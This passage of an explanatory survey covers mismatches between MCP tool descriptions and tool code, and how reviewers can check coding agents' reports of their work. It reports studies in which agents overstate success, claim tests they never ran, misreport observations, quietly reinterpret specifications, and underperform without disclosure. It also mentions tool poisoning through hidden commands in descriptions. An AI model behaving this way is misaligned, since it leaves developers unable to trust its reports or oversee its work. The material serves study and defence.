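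Popular servers in that study had substantial mismatches more often than unpopular ones. Among the 105 servers with at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, 26 (25%) had a substantial mismatch, compared with 14% of those with fewer than ten stars. This may be because popular servers have more functions than a README covers. The most severe mismatches were somewhat rarer among popular servers.

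### Wrong choices, failed calls and unintended effects

Shi and colleagues inferred the consequences from the code of eight real tools rather than from watching agents use them. One tool was supposed to provide local weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. An agent that picked it for a weather question would fail the task. Another, described as converting PDF files "locally", uploaded them to an outside service, so a user could agree to what seemed a private operation and have a confidential document leave the computer.

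A third tool submitted orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, the user had to approve each order first, but the code submitted orders without waiting for approval. An agent that believed the description would have no reason to ask the user itself. The developer may have been thinking of the confirmation that the agent's own software is supposed to show, in which case each side was relying on the other to get the user's approval.

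*From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording of tool descriptions and measured which tools models picked. When several servers offered the same function, models chose the one whose description met the paper's quality standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Since the servers did the same thing, the difference came from the text alone, and a description that overclaims could presumably attract more calls in the same way. The paper also found that 3,449 of 10,831 servers gave the wrong meaning for an input, which can easily make a call fail.

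### Accident and deception

Many mismatches can arise without dishonesty. In Python, a developer can let the MCP software reuse a function's docstring as the tool description, so an outdated docstring becomes the text a model acts on. Shi and colleagues think this also explains many of the missing descriptions, because a tool gets no description if its function has no docstring.

*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 407 bug reports about MCP servers. Fourteen concerned tools whose declared inputs didn't match the inputs they actually received. In five others, the tool logged an operation as successful even though it hadn't had the intended effect.

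A dishonest author can create the same gap on purpose, for example by describing a tool that steals data as a simple converter. The checker only compares the description with the code, so the same check works for accidental and deliberate mismatches, and an alarm is not evidence of bad intent. Once told about the mismatch, an honest developer will correct it, but a dishonest one may look for a way around the check.

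Shi and colleagues do not report testing their checker on code written to fool it. The checker is a language model, so false comments in that code might mislead it. It would also miss some tool poisoning attacks, in which an attacker hides commands to the model using the tool inside the tool's description, because the description may still match the code.

Before calling a tool, the agent needs to know what the call will do, and the code determines that. It can leave the question of whether to correct the description or the code to whoever repairs the tool. The order tool probably needs a real approval step, whereas the PDF converter may only need an accurate description.

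### Limiting what a tool can do

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) used descriptions alone to predict which outside data sources tools rely on. Reviewers who then read the code judged the predictions correct for 93.7% of tools, but they agreed less with the paper's risk ratings after seeing the code. From descriptions alone, an agent may therefore know roughly what a tool works with and still misjudge the danger.

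The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers label a tool, for example as read-only. The MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so an agent's software must not rely on labels from servers it doesn't trust. A guarantee has to come from a sandbox, which limits the files and connections a program can reach, or from network controls.

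Such limits work even when no one knows which part of a description is false. If the PDF converter has no network connection, it can't upload the file, and the failed upload reveals the mismatch. Limits help less when a tool needs the permission it misuses. A trading tool must be able to place orders, so the safeguard is a confirmation step outside the tool. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification requires the user's consent before any tool call. A sandbox on the user's computer also can't restrict a server that runs elsewhere. The user can only limit the data and account access that the server receives.

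Shi and colleagues recommend sandboxes and confirmation steps but did not test them. The argument for both is based on how they work rather than on measured reductions in harm.

### Trying a tool and checking its results

An agent can also make a trial call, but it has to choose one that would be harmless even if the description were wrong. If a search tool actually deletes the files it is supposed to find, searching for a throwaway file would reveal the fault without losing anything important.

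Trial calls can find errors. *PALADIN* (2025) describes ToolFuzz, a program that calls tools with many automatically generated inputs and looks for behavior that departs from the documentation. On 67 tools, it found over 20 times as many such failures as methods based on prompting a model. But trials have limits. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) ran tools because their descriptions weren't enough to establish what they did, but some tools depended on outside resources that the study couldn't control. A dishonest server could also behave well during a trial and differently later.

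Comparing each result with the tool's description would expose the weather tool, which returns exchange rates instead of a forecast, but not the PDF converter, which can upload the original and still return a good document. To catch a tool that reports success without doing anything, the agent has to check the outcome independently, for example by listing a folder after a deletion.

Models may not be suspicious enough to do this unprompted. In an artificial task described in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool returned it, but in none of 22 when the same code appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant. The experiment tested false results, not false descriptions, and none of these studies measured how often agents notice that a tool's behavior does not match its description.

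### Checks by registries

A registry, which lists servers for others to install, is better placed than the agent to check a tool's description against its behavior because it can often obtain the code or test the tool in advance. The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry does little of this. It verifies that a server comes from the account or web domain in its name but leaves security scanning to others, according to MCP documentation. Under the registry's policy, users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation".

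Anthropic has a stricter rule for its directory of connectors, which are servers that users can add to Claude. Its policy requires that descriptions "precisely match actual functionality", and developers must supply a test account. Reviewers run a functional test of each tool in connectors labeled "Verified", but Anthropic cautions that this is not a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards. A functional test can reveal a missing feature more easily than a hidden upload.

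We don't know whether such reviews make descriptions more accurate. Li and colleagues found substantial mismatches in 11% to 22% of servers, depending on the marketplace, but the marketplaces list different servers, so the difference in rates may have nothing to do with the marketplaces' checks. A registry with access to the code could run a checker like the one by Shi and colleagues. At the rates they measured, it would flag about one described tool in nine, and nearly all of those flags would be correct.

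A tool can change after a user approves it. PromptArmor, a security company, counted between 49 and 221 rewritten tool descriptions a week in May and June 2026 (*Claude and GPT connectors change every 9 minutes*). *MCP-38* (2026) explains that MCP has no built-in way to confirm that a tool is the same as when the user approved it. The paper recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the approved definition, which would reveal any later edit to the text but not a change to the code behind an unchanged description.

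A tool that matches its description may stop matching it when its code changes. Docker ties each server it builds for its catalog to one exact version of the source code and has AI agents review updates. The settings on a running server can still change what it does, which *Exposed by Design* (2026) gives as a reason to test live servers as well as source code. If a server runs on its developer's own machines, a registry can test its answers but can't see whether the approved code produces them.

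## Checking what coding agents say they did

A coding agent's report describes what the agent changed, what it tested and whether it finished. Unlike a tool description, which applies to every call, the report covers one piece of work. It may be a pull-request description, a final message to the user or a progress note for the next agent. Developers rarely watch every step, so the report is often all they read before accepting the work.

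### How a report differs from a comment

Comments usually become wrong because the code changes and they aren't updated, but a coding agent's report can be false from the start. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to fix errors about missing database tables. It added calls to a setup routine and reported that this "ensures tables exist". But the routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

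If an agent reports that all tests passed and a colleague edits the code the next day, the report is still true of the earlier run. It is misleading only if someone takes it to describe the current program, which can easily happen when one agent continues another's work from its notes.

Training may also push agents towards claiming success. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that current rewards favor correct code and answers that sound finished, because honest reporting is harder to measure. The paper does not test this idea, but *AgentSWE* (2026) provides some support. Its agents had to build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine of their reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the false reports came from ordinary carelessness, some agents should also have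 reported failure when they had succeeded, although such mistakes may be harder to detect.

An agent's work leaves records, such as the commands it ran and their output. If a report misdescribes a past action, the report needs correcting, like the detective's record in Anscombe's example. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when it had added only 4, so the remedy was to change 14 to 10. But whether a job is "done" also depends on what the user asked for. If the agent wrongly says so, the user can ask it either to withdraw the claim or to finish the job.

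### How well pull-request descriptions match the changes

*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, by Gong, Pinna and colleagues, covers 23,247 pull requests by five agents. The group gave each description a similarity score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 s_s + 0.4 s_f + 0.3 s_t

Here s_s measures whether the description's length suits the amount of changed code. s_f measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, and s_t measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The group rated a description as highly inconsistent if s was below 0.61.

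A description might mention new tests when the agent changed no test file. If s_f is 0 and the other two parts are perfect, s is 0.6, just low enough to count as highly inconsistent. But a description that says "Fixes the crash" could score 1 even if the program still crashes, because the score doesn't depend on what the code does.

| Agent | Pull requests | Rated highly inconsistent | Accepted, if highly inconsistent | Accepted, all others |
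|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| All five | 23,247 | 1.7% | 28.3% | 80.0% |

The 1.7% differs from the true rate of misleading descriptions because the score makes errors. When two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, the score had a precision of 74% and a recall of 55%. Those percentages would fit a sample with 42 clearly misaligned descriptions, where the score caught 23 of them and flagged 8 others. If the same precision and recall held for the whole collection, the true rate would be about 2.4%.

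It is probably higher, because the group chose the 600 to cover the range of scores, which over-represented low scores. Of the 569 descriptions in the sample that the score cleared, 19 should have been flagged. If the same share was wrongly cleared everywhere, the true rate would be about 4.6%.

The group also classified 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions. Of these, 45.4% described changes the agent had not made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of generic or placeholder text.

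Copilot accounts for much of the gap in acceptance. It produced 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and reviewers accepted only eight of Copilot's. For the other four agents together, reviewers accepted about 62% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 82% of the rest. High inconsistency was still associated with lower acceptance when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.

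The descriptions may not have caused the rejections. The group advises reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress), which suggests that some of the pull requests were unfinished. A reviewer would reject an empty change whatever its description.

Gong and colleagues did not compare agents with people, but two other studies of the same collection did and found little difference. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) measured how similar each description was to the changed lines, in wording and in meaning as represented by language models. Agents scored slightly higher than people on all four measures, with a median of 0.83 against 0.81 on one of them.

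Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared each description with its commit messages. People's descriptions matched slightly better, with a median similarity of 0.88 against 0.86 for agents. Agents' commit messages matched the code better than people's did, at 0.72 against 0.68.

These results are compatible with those of Gong and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, which excludes about 72% of those that Gong and colleagues rated highly inconsistent. Pham and Ghaleb's first comparison was between two texts that usually had the same author, so a false claim repeated in both would raise the score.

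Similarity of meaning is also a poor test of whether a description is true, since "adds a lock" and "removes a lock" are about the same subject. Gong and colleagues tried such a measure, and it flagged 60% of all pull requests, but its precision on the hand-labelled sample was only 8%.

### Checking each claim against the record

Yang and colleagues checked reports more directly, comparing the claims in 435 work reports from real sessions against the conversation and the recorded commands. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

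This figure is much higher than 1.7% partly because a report makes several claims and is counted if even one is bad. The accuracy figures for the group's detector imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in its test, or a fifth, were false or unsupported. An unsupported claim may also turn out to be true. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used the same source of sessions but counted only severe overselling, which it found in 1.8% of sessions.

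To see what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues studied 339 others that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected:

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" after keeping only the line of a checker's output that gave the number of files checked |
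| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent program without isolating that component |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered the previous version |

Some claims had more than one problem. The shares also include only mistakes that users noticed, so they may under-represent mistakes that are hard to spot.

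In most of these examples the agent had done real work. The 225 tests had passed and the older version was healthy, so a reviewer who confirmed only those facts would have accepted a false report.

The group's detector, FaithDetector, uses a language model to find each claim in a report and compare it with the record. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims with 91% precision. When the researchers simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60% with 79% precision. The test used reports as they naturally occurred instead of equal numbers of good and bad ones, so the precision should hold for similar sessions. The researchers caution that their labels may share errors with the detector.

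### False claims about testing

An agent can report a successful test that it never ran, or that it ran on different code. In *AgentSWE*, six of the nine contradicted reports came from tasks in which the agent had to create a new agent. In four of those six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output for both development cases, but the submitted file differed from every version it had run. A report like this may have been true of an earlier version, like a comment that goes out of date within a single session.

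*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents and confirmed 13 cases in which an agent overclaimed completion. In one, OpenCode reported that its one test passed, but its code failed all three of the study's hidden tests. In another, Codex CLI began its message by saying that both functions were implemented, then admitted that its own tests failed because a package was missing. No agent marked a test to be skipped in any of the 504 steps examined.

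Outright pretence also appears to be uncommon. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small tasks, each with a shortcut that would look like finished work. In 12 runs each, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut.

Developers' own tests suggest that newer models make fewer false claims. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than its earlier models to leave flawed code unreported. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic measured dishonest-summary rates for code of 4.6% for the newer model and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such rates depend on the tasks a developer chooses, so they don't show how often summaries are false in ordinary work.

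Honesty about finished tasks also doesn't guarantee honesty elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model falsely claimed to have completed tasks less often than previous models did. But when instructed to assert something false, it complied more often than other recent Claude models if it judged the harm to be low.

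Tang and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite trend. They examined 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent had done, and 22.58% involved inaccurate reports. That share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the total number of episodes per user message fell, so false reports may not have become more common. They also couldn't count false reports that nobody noticed.

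### Accepting work that falls short of the specification

An agent can sincerely report that it has met a requirement because it has quietly changed what the requirement means. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, define this problem by three conditions:

1. The agent considers an option that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
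2. It commits to another option that does not.
3. It accepts this second option because the option meets the requirement under premises of the agent's own, which don't follow from the description.

One task concerned cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects. If some fields fail to convert, the refine() method should fix them with new data "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have been correct, but then chose to merge in all the new data, which could overwrite the converted fields.

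The agent justified this by interpreting "preserving" to mean only that the fields would still exist in the result, and it called its choice "likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

Across 113 tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna reported 90 such choices in 61 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash reported 227 in 105 tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna's most common justification was that the requirement could mean something else, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's was that some of the required cases would never arise. Other justifications were that a weaker version was good enough or that two requirements conflicted.

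These counts don't measure defects in finished code. The agents reported the choices before writing any, and sometimes they were still undecided.

To get the agents to disclose these choices, Wang and Zhang sent each one a message that appeared to come from the task description's maintainers, asking where the description might need to change. They then admitted that the maintainers had not sent the message and asked the agent to check each reported choice against the original task.

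This raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. In a single run without the maintainers' role, the success rate was 43.4%, the same as with no intervention. Agents evidently don't treat these choices as mistakes, so asking them to look for mistakes doesn't help much.

A reviewer can miss the error too, because "The method preserves structured fields" sounds like a plain statement of fact and doesn't show what the agent meant by "preserves." To find the error, the reviewer has to compare the code with the original requirement without adopting the agent's interpretation.

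### What a passed test leaves unproved

A passed test shows only that a particular version of a program met a particular condition in that run. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to extend. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. But it hung as soon as the user tried it with the real program.

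The expected result may also be wrong, especially if the agent derived it from faulty code. Even a correct expected result can appear for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) reports an example involving a bug in Django, a set of Python tools for building websites.

Programs often hold output in memory and send it on later, and a flush makes them send it at once. Django had a wrapper around an output stream, but calling flush() on the wrapper did not flush the stream underneath. The official test for the repair did the following:

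1. Write "Working..." to the wrapper.
2. Call flush() on the wrapper.
3. Write "OK".
4. Check whether anything had flushed the underlying stream.

One model, Qwen3-Coder, changed the wrapper to flush on every write but didn't fix flush() itself. The test passed because the writes in steps 1 and 3 had flushed the stream. When Gao cleared the record after a write and then called flush(), nothing happened. The change also caused an error with outputs that support writing but not flushing, which had worked before.

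Another model, Devstral, repaired flush() correctly. The official test failed before each model's change and passed after it, so the test result alone could not distinguish the correct repair from the faulty one.

### Sorting the claims in a pull request

A reviewer can't check every sentence of a report in the same way. Take this made-up pull-request description:

> This change fixes get_price(), which returned cents instead of euros. It divides the result by 100 and adds a test for a product costing €12.50. No caller converts the price itself. I ran the full test suite before submitting, and all 214 tests pass. I changed the function instead of the stored prices because that was safer.

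| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The function now divides by 100, and there is a new test | Read the change |
| No caller converts the price itself | Search the rest of the code |
| All 214 tests pass | Run them again on the submitted version |
| The agent ran the full suite before submitting | Read a log that the agent cannot edit |
| The agent changed the function because that was safer | No direct check |

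Reading the change would expose the most common type of mismatch that Gong and colleagues found, in which an agent describes a change it never made. It won't show whether the claim about callers is true, because the callers are in code the agent didn't change. That claim matters because the repair would break any caller that already divides by a hundred.

**Running the tests again** shows whether they pass now, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much whether the agent really ran them. The reviewer should test the exact version that the project will accept, because the agent may have edited the code after its last test. Some results are hard to reproduce, such as those from a test against an outside service that has since changed.

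**Logs** are the best evidence for claims about past actions. The log has to come from software outside the agent's control, because a progress file the agent wrote is just another report. In *Hearsay* (2026), checking such a log caught all 11 runs in which researchers had made a failed test appear to pass and flagged none of the 14 normal runs. The reviewer still has to read the output and check which version of the code it concerns, because a log can show that a command ran even if the command ran no tests, as happened in pyflow.

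A reviewer has no record of an agent's **reasons and motives** to compare with its report. The agent's written reasoning is at most a clue to them. In CodeCrash, GPT-4o's final answer matched false comments that its written steps didn't mention. Effort is also hard to judge from a report. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done weaker work on some tasks without disclosing it.

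However, the reviewer of get_price() doesn't need to know the agent's motive to decide whether changing the function is safer than changing the stored prices. The reviewer can find out by checking what else uses those prices.
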